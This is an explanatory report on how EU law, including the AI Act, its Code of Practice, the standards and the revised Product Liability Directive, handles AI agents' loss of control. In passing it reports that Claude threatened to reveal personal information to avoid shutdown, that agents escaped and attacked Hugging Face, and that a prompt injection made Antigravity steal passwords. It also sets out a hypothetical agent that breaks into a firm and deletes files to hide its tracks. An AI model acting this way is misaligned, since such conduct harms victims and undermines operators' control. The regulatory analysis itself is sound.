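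Monitoring continues afterwards, and the Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Each deadline starts when the provider learns that its model may have been involved. Virkkunen has said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In such cases, the deadline does not start until the company learns of its model's possible involvement.

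### No notified body and no certificate

This procedure is not a conformity assessment. No notified body examines the model, and the provider receives no certificate and affixes no CE mark. The AI Office receives the framework and the Model Report, but the provider can release the model without the Office's approval of either. The warehouse robot with a learned detector could not go on sale until a notified body had certified its safety system, whereas an outside evaluator who finds the coding model unsafe can report this but cannot keep the model off the market.

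Under the Code, each provider also sets its own acceptance criteria, including what level of autonomy or deception is unacceptable, so two providers could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. The Machinery Regulation, by contrast, states that nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command. Providers' criteria must be appropriate, and the AI Office can challenge them, but only one provider at a time and without a fixed legal limit to apply.

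In other respects the Code suits loss of control better than conformity assessment does. It starts from what the model can do and tends to do, rather than from the use its provider has specified, so it covers an agent that misbehaves while doing the job it was sold for. It also assesses both the model and its provider, as Jacobs and colleagues recommend for systems that learn, though the provider does most of the assessment itself.

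### Whether following the Code gives a presumption of conformity

Following the Code gives providers no presumption of conformity, although legal commentary sometimes credits it with the same effect as a harmonised standard. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only compliance with a European harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity", and only as far as the standard covers the duties in question.

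A signatory can present its work under the Code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission may find it insufficient. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence. Signing still has advantages. The Commission said in its 2025 guidelines that it would focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that other providers could expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

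A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard, such as Meta, must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it apply to Meta as much as to OpenAI.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Until August 2026 the Commission could not compel providers to cooperate. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access.

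Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August.

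Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with its duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also tell the provider to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. KultureGeek gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

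Mondaq adds that the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model. It can therefore deal with both OpenAI's models and the agents OpenAI builds on them. When another company builds an agent on OpenAI's model, a national authority generally supervises the agent.

### How the Commission has used its powers

In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, in two groups. One group, on safety and security, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to Virkkunen's remarks in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The other group, on copyright and training data, has little to do with loss of control. Virkkunen said it went to about 20 recipients, while Mondaq reports more than 30.

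In its safety requests, the AI Office asked companies how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models on the market. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Office also sent the companies guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Virkkunen told TVN24 that it did so because advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and evaluators need enough time.

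The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. On the same day, the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, held a special meeting. According to the European Commission, the meeting covered incidents of loss of control, the monitoring of models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

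On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked a complete picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. According to KultureGeek, the companies replied on 24 November.

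In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. None of these accounts mentions a compulsory model evaluation, a restriction, a recall or a fine. Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of them, requests for information.

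### Whether the AI Office can enforce the rules

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the AI Act, agrees with the Commission that the legal powers are sufficient. He told Soares that the AI Office can get access to models, run independent evaluations, require mitigation and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. But he thinks the office lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

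The staffing figures partly support him. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 have to review frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports from about ten leading developers, and be ready to test models that even their developers find hard to evaluate. The office can bring in outside experts, but its own staff have to decide what to ask them and whether their findings justify a recall.

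Axel Voss, another member of the Parliament, considers enforcement of the AI Act too weak, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who was interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Uuk says one of Voss's complaints is that companies are not taking sufficient measures against losing control of their models. If Voss is right, companies are failing to meet an existing duty to mitigate this risk, which is a different problem from a gap in the law.

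Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that even the strongest powers would prevent the next incident. He told Soares that a provider facing a restriction can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another. He would like regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem. The Commission could try to impose such a limit under Article 93, but it would have to evaluate the model before requiring a risk-reduction measure.

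## The case that product-safety law does not fit autonomous agents

Benifei and Voss want the AI Office to enforce the AI Act more firmly. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that enforcement alone would be enough. They accept that the Act covers agents, and they think its approach is arguably right for traditional AI and even for chatbots, but they argue that it works badly for systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

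Other critics have made related arguments, though not all independently. In June 2025 the Future Society, a non-profit where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, published *Ahead of the Curve*. Oueslati co-wrote the report, which covers agents under the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues quote its conclusion that the technical standards under development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Gardhouse and colleagues build on the report and also cite older criticism of the Act as a whole, including Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit's 2025 article on the Act's position between product safety and fundamental rights, and Sandra Wachter's 2024 article on the Act's limitations and loopholes.

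### A product without a clear boundary

An assessor has to know what counts as part of a product, what risks it carries and who is responsible for it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act treats all three as settled once a system goes into use.

The main example is a small vending business that Anthropic had its model Claude run in the company's office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and tried to make a profit, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second AI agent acting as "CEO", and the shop did much better. But when the same system ran a shop at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

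An assessor who had watched the improved version at Anthropic might reasonably have passed it. The difference at the newspaper was the setting, including the customers. A substantial modification is a change to the system itself, so the move would not have required a new assessment. The losses were trivial, and Anthropic could have closed the shop at any time, so this was at most a Deviation. The same difficulty would arise with an agent that manages a hospital's supplies.

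Responsibility is also hard to assign. A company's invoice agent might run on one firm's model, inside a second firm's software, with a payment tool from a third. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the maker of the payment tool is neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act, so its role in managing risk is mostly left to contracts. The model's provider cannot foresee every combination of tools and permissions. The company, as the deployer, decides which accounts the agent can reach, but its duties are light even for a high-risk system. It must monitor the system, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

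Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so Gardhouse and colleagues' claim that they need not put the provider's oversight measures into practice seems too strong. But it is unclear whether this duty would oblige a deployer to build, say, an elaborate approval system for payments. The division of roles also matters after an accident. A provider must report a serious incident only if someone can establish a causal link to its system or model, and in the invoice example the evidence could be spread over four organisations.

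Nannini and colleagues agree that agents strain the Act's assumptions, but they think providers can do more to comply than legal critics suggest. The Act does not define an agent. They think this was deliberate, because lawmakers wanted to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture. The Act's definition of an AI system already mentions autonomy and the ability to adapt after deployment. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the external actions an agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

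Such an inventory gives the product a rough boundary. For the invoice agent, it might show that the agent can read one mailbox, compare invoices with purchase orders and release payments up to a fixed sum. An assessor could test those limits. The method works less well for an agent that can browse the whole web or write and run its own code, since nobody can list everything it might do. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft cybersecurity standard treats open-ended code execution as a risk. They also want providers to limit an agent's privileges outside the generative model, in ordinary software that the model cannot bypass.

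They argue that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, a harsher conclusion than any in Gardhouse and colleagues. If they are right, the Act fits such agents well enough to keep them out of the listed uses. The weakness would then be that the provider usually both classifies the agent and checks it.

### How a general agent can avoid the strict duties

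Providers describe the intended purpose of their own systems, so a company can sell an agent that books travel, edits files and writes code without intending it for any of the eight areas that would make it high-risk. Customers may then connect it to their bank accounts and servers. Gardhouse and colleagues object that each new connection raises the risk without changing the legal duties.

Even a provider acting in good faith may not know which class its agent belongs to. Experts asked by the AppliedAI Initiative to classify 106 uses of AI could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of them. That study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers agreed the Act's final text, so the share might be lower now. But Gardhouse and colleagues find similar doubts about agents. The Act's high-risk list mentions vocational training institutions, and it is unclear whether this includes an agent that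 trains a company's own staff on the job. An agent that analyses leases is ordinarily not high-risk, but it might become so if someone uses it in a lawsuit for something close to evaluating evidence for a court.

The European Commission has tried to stop providers from using disclaimers to avoid high-risk classification. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, say that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the banned use. For example, if a company's website shows its office agent ranking job applicants, the company cannot avoid high-risk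 classification by forbidding recruitment in its terms.

The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by keeping a person involved, because human involvement does not change the purpose or area of use. Adding a recruiter to a hiring process, for example, does not lower an agent's class. By the same reasoning, removing all human involvement from a coding agent does not raise its class, so autonomy has no effect on classification even though it matters a great deal for loss of control.

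The draft guidelines answer the complaint about disclaimers fairly well, provided that the final version keeps the relevant text. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

They also let a provider lawfully keep a very capable agent out of the high-risk class by clearly and consistently excluding the listed uses in its contracts, manuals and advertising. Doing so brings a second advantage under the July 2026 amendments. If a customer turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally help by supplying documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt the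 system for high-risk use. The employer who screens CVs with Copilot could therefore take on a provider's duties without any right under this rule to Microsoft's help.

For loss of control, the list of high-risk uses is a larger problem than the loopholes in the definition of intended purpose. The list covers sensitive areas such as education, employment and justice, where a wrong decision can damage someone's life, but not abilities such as running code on a live server or spending money unsupervised. Closing every loophole would bring more recruitment agents under the strict rules, but an agent that can wipe a production database would usually remain outside them. The Commission can add uses to the list, but not abilities.

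### Measuring and overseeing an agent

If an agent does count as high-risk, its provider must meet Article 15's requirements of accuracy, robustness and consistent performance. These requirements suit a system that reads X-rays, because someone can compare its answers with known diagnoses. Gardhouse and colleagues ask what accuracy would mean for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. The agent has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local policy, and no single allocation is correct. The consistency requirement does not help much, because assessors usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

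They consider robustness the most suitable of the three, because it concerns whether behaviour remains stable as conditions change. But Article 15 describes it mainly in terms of technical faults and backup systems, and an agent can do harm without a technical fault. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, for example, learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude worked in a simulated company with a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It read in the company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they changed their minds. Claude had understood its goal correctly, and a backup system would not have prevented the threat.

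The critics may be reading Article 15 too narrowly. Its robustness rule covers faults that arise from interactions, and the preamble to the Act mentions "harmful or otherwise undesirable behavior" and unexpected situations. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the article could cover failures among several agents. Article 9's duty to manage risks might also cover such cases when the provider can reasonably reduce the risk.

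The objection about accuracy is also weaker for loss of control than for the quality of an agent's work. There is no way to measure how accurately an agent allocated housing, but anyone with the logs can check whether it approved a payment without authority. A provider could count such breaches over thousands of trial runs and set a maximum rate. The Act does not prescribe this measure, but it requires testing against measures and thresholds set in advance, and a standard could include this one.

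Article 14's rules on human oversight are harder to defend. An agent may take hundreds of actions while its overseer reads the first one, or hand parts of the work to other agents. An automatic cut-off needs a trigger, and engineers can only program triggers for events they have thought of. Stopping the agent may not undo the damage. A metal press is safe once it stands still, but an agent halted while moving a customer database may leave the records split between the old and new databases, and nobody can recall the emails it has already sent.

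Close supervision removes much of the reason for buying an agent, because a firm that has to approve every step saves little work. Providers can instead require approval only for consequential actions. The agent could read and draft alone but wait for a person before paying, deleting or publishing. Article 14 requires oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate", which seems to permit this. Training a model to ask first did not prevent Operator's unwanted purchase, so a payment system that blocks payments until the user confirms them would be more reliable.

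The company building the agent often lacks the information it needs to design human oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues find that model providers' disclosure duties are not detailed enough. A provider can report good results across many tasks and add only general warnings about weaknesses, and its customers have few legal means of demanding more. The Code of Practice treats evasion of human oversight as something to look for, but it offers little guidance on controlling an agent in operation and does not discuss a model-level emergency stop.

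### Self-assessment against unfinished standards

Providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so they depend on harmonised standards to work out what the Act's general wording requires. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed both that date and an extended deadline of August 2025.

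The first harmonised standard reached the Official Journal in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The other standards were still in development then, according to the Parliament's note. The table combines that note with the January 2026 drafts that Nannini and colleagues describe and a later list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website.

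| Standard | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published, with its reference in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development |
| Part 2 of prEN 18229 in January 2026, apparently moved since | Accuracy and robustness | In development |
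| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Technical details of logging | In development |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language processing | In development |

The finished standard concerns the provider's organisation. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider following it gains a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. The presumption does not cover risk management, human oversight or robustness, which matter most for an agent that might exceed its authority.

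The delay in standards may be temporary, but providers' deadlines no longer depend on it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that lawmakers chose fixed dates for the high-risk duties. The provider of a recruitment agent must comply from 2 December 2027, even if there is still no standard on human oversight. Without one, it would have to judge for itself what Article 14's general wording requires.

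The effort to catch up can also leave gaps in the standards. In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry has a positive outcome. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six of the most delayed drafts. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. If an expert objects during the enquiry that a draft overlooks agents, and the draft passes anyway, the first version will be published with that gap. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and say that work on the next version will start immediately after publication.

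The drafters have given agents some attention. According to Nannini and colleagues, the risk management draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, and people involved in the work have publicly recognised agents as a distinct challenge. But research classifying attacks on agents came too late for the cybersecurity draft that Nannini and colleagues examined. They could describe most of the drafts only in outline because the texts were confidential.

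Critics also worry about who drafts the standards. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the members of the responsible committee, JTC 21, come largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups may take part, but many lack the money or do not know that they can. Companies have long helped write European product standards, and they understand the technology. But more depends on the standards under the AI Act than under earlier product laws. The accuracy standard, for instance, will specify metrics and methods but not how accurate a system must be, so each provider will choose its own threshold.

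An industry majority does not prove that companies have weakened the standards, but the public has had trouble checking whether they have. One complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The dispute went to the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November that she had asked the Commission to make standards development more open.

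### Software agents outside the high-risk class

The AI Act requires no conformity assessment for an agent that is not high-risk, whether or not the standards are finished. Nannini and colleagues set out which laws apply to common types of agent. For an agent that writes and deploys code, they list the AI Act's transparency rules and, if the code goes into products with digital elements, the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software. Neither requires the provider to show that the agent will keep to its task.

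The Cyber Resilience Act covers security, which is narrower than safety. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an attack on Google's coding agent Antigravity in which hidden instructions on a website led the agent to steal its user's passwords and code. A security law deals with that kind of weakness. But if an agent deletes a database because it misjudged its task, there may be no attacker or security flaw.

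The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products that have no safety rules of their own, but on one reading it excludes standalone software. It defines a product as "any item" without mentioning software. The Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive both mention software explicitly, which suggests that lawmakers left it out of the Regulation deliberately.

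This reading is probably too strict. Manufacturers must consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" under the General Product Safety Regulation, although this could refer to physical products such as smart toys. The AI Act's preamble describes the regulation as a safety net for AI systems that relate to products but are not high-risk. The best evidence is Article 11 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies much of the regulation to products with digital elements, including software, for risks that Act does not cover itself. Lawmakers would probably not have written this if the regulation could never apply to software.

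A consumer who installs an agent on a laptop therefore probably has some protection. But most of the gap in covering loss of control remains. The General Product Safety Regulation protects consumers' health and safety, so it would not normally help someone whose agent emptied a bank account or deleted family photographs. It does not cover agents made for businesses that consumers are unlikely to use, which would exclude many coding agents. An agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers may also fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, in which case the argument from Article 11 would not apply. Even where the General Product Safety Regulation applies, the manufacturer carries out its own risk analysis, with no notified body and no CE mark.

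### Overseeing the developer instead

Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to pay more attention to agents' surroundings, including their tools, permissions and interfaces, and to keep monitoring agents in use. Under the AI Act, regulators receive much of their information before or around the time of sale, and later updates can take the form of periodic reports. A report that was accurate when filed may be out of date once customers connect the agent to new tools. As a start, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that providers and authorities already collect.

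Gardhouse and colleagues also discuss laws that attach duties to the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act apply according to characteristics of the company, so nobody has to determine an agent's intended purpose before the duties begin. But both laws apply only to large developers, and a small company can also release a dangerous agent. The EU's rules for the most capable models are similar, although they apply according to characteristics of the model rather than the company. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Code of Practice a comparatively thorough response to agents that perform unreliably, but think it works less well when an agent gradually adopts harmful strategies over a long task.

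Continuous monitoring would demand more of regulators than the present system does. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000. The UK's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000 for comparable roles, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, pays engineers $200,000 to $340,000. The office also has no clear plan for obtaining the computing power for such testing. If it struggles to review reports, it is very unlikely to be able to monitor thousands of agents in operation.

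Outside auditors could do some of the work. Illinois comes closest to this model with SB 315, which provides for audits of AI developers from 2028. An auditor can examine how a company tests its agents and responds to warnings without first deciding whether the agents are meant for recruitment or for writing code. But audits happen at intervals, so they don't provide the constant view that Gardhouse and colleagues have in mind. They also cover only the developer, so in the invoice example the company that gave the agent access to its bank account would not be audited.

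## The case for making providers pay for what their systems do

Assessors and auditors have to decide what to look for before anything goes wrong, while a court hearing a compensation claim starts from the harm and works back to the product that caused it. Supporters of stronger liability see this as its main advantage in addressing loss-of-control risks, because a provider can owe compensation even if no standard mentions the behaviour and nobody had to assess the agent. Under European law, this argument works fairly well for people who are injured or lose private property, but badly for companies and other organisations, which were the known victims of the break-ins in July 2026.

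### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. The directive applies whether the software runs on a customer's laptop or on the provider's servers, so it covers agents that may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the preamble, the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for its defects.

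The directive also works quite well for products made by several companies. If a household agent contains another firm's defective model, an injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then divide the liability between them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

The manufacturer is liable for a component only if it added the component or agreed to its addition. Merely making a connection technically possible, or failing to forbid it, does not count as agreement. So if a customer connects an agent to an unknown firm's payment tool, the agent's provider is not liable for a defect in the tool. The provider may still be liable for a defect in the agent, because a court must consider how other products could foreseeably affect the agent. An agent that obeys any instruction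 a connected tool sends might be defective for that reason alone.

### When a learning product is defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, considering all the circumstances. Under Article 7(2)(c), those circumstances include the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features after it is sold. Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe, so a provider can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in the manual.

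Recital 32 goes further, providing that a manufacturer whose design allows a product to "develop unexpected behaviour" should still have to pay for the harm that results. This is the closest the directive comes to making providers pay for loss of control. But the recital is in the preamble, and Article 7 itself only requires courts to take learning into account. The claimant must still show that the product was less safe than the public may expect, which unexpected behaviour alone does not prove. For example, few courts would call a robot vacuum cleaner defective because it had learned to nudge chair legs.

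Whether a model keeps learning or is frozen matters less under the Product Liability Directive than under the Machinery Regulation. Article 7(2)(c) of the Directive is about products that keep changing, but the general test of defectiveness applies to every product, including one that runs on a frozen model.

A CE mark is no defence. Complying with legal requirements exempts a manufacturer from liability only if those requirements themselves caused the defect. But if a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective.

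### Control after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Without an exception, this defence would defeat many claims about products that learn, because their harmful behaviour often develops after sale. Article 11(2) therefore removes the defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The preamble makes clear that this exception covers machine-learning algorithms.

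The definition of control is broad enough to include a manufacturer that can still send software updates, even if it never sends one. Most providers of agents can update them at any time, so they will rarely be able to use this defence. This may differ if the owner fails to install a safety update that the manufacturer supplied.

Liability normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period. Under the preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification. An agent sold before 9 December 2026 remains under the 1985 directive. A substantial modification in 2027 could probably bring that agent under the new rules, because the law would then treat it as a new product.

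### Disclosure and presumptions

The provider holds most of the evidence a claimant needs. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in a form outsiders can understand. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

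The worker whose foot the warehouse robot ran over could use Article 9 of the directive to ask for the robot's safety records. Even if the manufacturer objects that, under the Machinery Regulation, these records serve only to prove conformity to the authorities, a court may well order their disclosure, because the directive makes no exception for them.

Article 10 then lets the court presume a defect, apart from the case of a breached safety requirement, if:

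- the defendant does not disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose;
- the product caused the damage through an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use;
- proving the defect would be excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The last of these presumptions matters most for AI. It can also apply to the causal link, and the preamble lists machine learning among the things that can make a case hard enough to prove for the presumption to apply. A claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or why that makes the case hard to prove. The manufacturer can still rebut every presumption, for example with logs showing that the owner had overridden the brakes.

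### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The most important remaining defence for AI providers is the *development-risk defence* in Article 11(1)(e). A provider avoids liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the provider itself knew, so a provider that overlooked a published paper on the problem cannot use the defence.

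Article 11(2) does not remove this defence for software under the manufacturer's control. That control can still weaken the defence, because the relevant period includes the whole time the manufacturer controls the product. If researchers discover a dangerous tendency a year after the sale, a provider that could have sent an update will find it hard to rely on what people knew at launch.

In a loss-of-control case, liability will depend largely on how the court describes the defect. A provider might say that the defect was one strategy the agent invented, which no test known to science could have revealed. The claimant might say that the defect was the agent's ability to invent harmful strategies, which researchers have known about for years. The new directive's preamble favours the claimant, since it says manufacturers are expected to design software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour.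 No court has yet had to choose between these descriptions under the directive.

Member states can also restrict the defence. They may keep existing laws that make manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects, or introduce new ones for specific categories of products if these are proportionate and in the public interest. A country could, for example, remove the defence only for household robots.

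### Who may claim, and for what

Only natural persons (human beings, not companies) have a right to compensation under the directive. They need not have bought or used the product, so a passer-by knocked down by a delivery robot can claim, as can the robot's owner. An insurer that has compensated the victim can take over the claim if national law or the insurance contract allows it.

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes. Destruction or corruption of data is covered if the victim does not use the data professionally. Neither a contract nor national law may cap the compensation. Pure economic loss (financial loss without injury, damaged property or destroyed data) and breaches of privacy do not by themselves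 give rise to a claim.

The family photographs that an agent deleted while tidying a folder would count as damage under the directive, unless the owner could restore them from a backup at no cost. But their value is mostly sentimental, and national law determines whether the owner is compensated for that. The directive would almost certainly not cover Operator's unwanted purchase, because the customer lost only money. It would not cover the wiped production database either, because the data were used for professional purposes.

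### A kitchen robot that burns its owner

Suppose that in 2027 a company starts selling a household robot that carries dishes from the stove to the table. Over several months, the robot learns from its own trips that the owner usually stands still while cooking and that the shortest route to the table passes close behind her. One evening she steps back as the robot passes with a pan of soup, and the soup scalds her leg.

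The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances, so its rules on learning machines may never have applied to the robot, but this does not affect the owner's claim. As a natural person who was injured, she can claim her medical costs, her lost earnings and the price of her ruined trousers. She cannot claim the price of the robot under the directive, though she may have a claim against the seller under her contract.

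The claimant would argue that the public can expect a kitchen robot not to carry boiling liquid within reach of someone who might move. Under Article 7(2)(c), a court has to take into account that the robot learned the route after the sale. A warning in the manual that routes may change would not relieve the manufacturer of liability.

The manufacturer might reply that the habit did not exist when the robot left the factory. Article 11(2) rules out this defence as long as the company can update the robot's software. If the robot learned entirely offline and the company could not update it, the defence might be available. The owner could then answer that the robot was defective from the start, because it had no rule to keep hot pans away from people whatever it learned.

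To prove her case, she would request the robot's movement logs and the company's test results. If the company were ordered to hand them over and refused, the court would presume a defect. If the records were too complicated to show why the robot took that route, she could rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases. She would probably meet its other condition by showing that the robot regularly passed close behind her with hot food.

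The development-risk defence would be hard to establish. The company would have to prove that nobody with the best available knowledge could have discovered that a robot rewarded for short routes might pass too close to people. Engineers have long dealt with this hazard in factories. The owner therefore has a strong claim, although the court could reduce her compensation if, for instance, she negligently ignored a safety update.

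### An agent that breaks into a company

Now suppose a software agent has to find information for a report. It discovers that a small engineering firm has the information, guesses an administrator's password and enters the firm's servers. It deletes some project files to cover its tracks, and the firm spends €200,000 on investigators and rebuilding its systems. Nobody told the agent to break in. This case is much closer to loss of control than the accident with the soup.

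Because the firm is not a natural person, the claim fails under Article 5, no matter how defective the agent was or how carelessly the provider tested it.

If the victim were a self-employed engineer, who is a natural person, most of the claim would still fail under Article 6. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the engineer also used it privately. It excludes physical property only if the owner used it exclusively for work. If the agent had destroyed a laptop that the engineer also used at home, she could therefore claim for the laptop but not for the project files on it. The cost of investigating the intrusion would probably count as pure economic loss, at least for any part that did not result from damage the directive covers.

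A provider that was only testing the agent has another defence. Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive treats a company that develops software for its own use as a manufacturer, and *putting into service* includes the first commercial use in the Union of a product that was never sold. A bank in Frankfurt that builds an agent and uses it to handle its customers' accounts would therefore probably have put it into service, but a developer in California testing an unreleased model probably would not have.

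Some people affected by the same break-in could still claim. If the agent destroyed employees' private photographs stored on the firm's servers, the employees could claim as natural persons who had lost private data. If an agent brought down a hospital's computers and a patient died because treatment came too late, the patient's family could have a claim, though they would have to prove causation. The hospital could not recover its own losses under the directive. In a Bounded loss of control, the directive might therefore compensate people who were physically hurt but leave much of the economic damage uncompensated.

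The engineering firm could still sue under ordinary national liability law, which the directive leaves in place. But it would usually have to prove that the provider was at fault, and it could not rely on the directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have given claimants access to technical documentation and eased their burden of proof in non-contractual liability claims (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

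### Employers, wild animals and AI developers

American law presents a similar difficulty. In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Gabriel Weil compared the agents with human employees in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* Employers in the United States are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. If an employee had broken into the platform to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed that person carefully.

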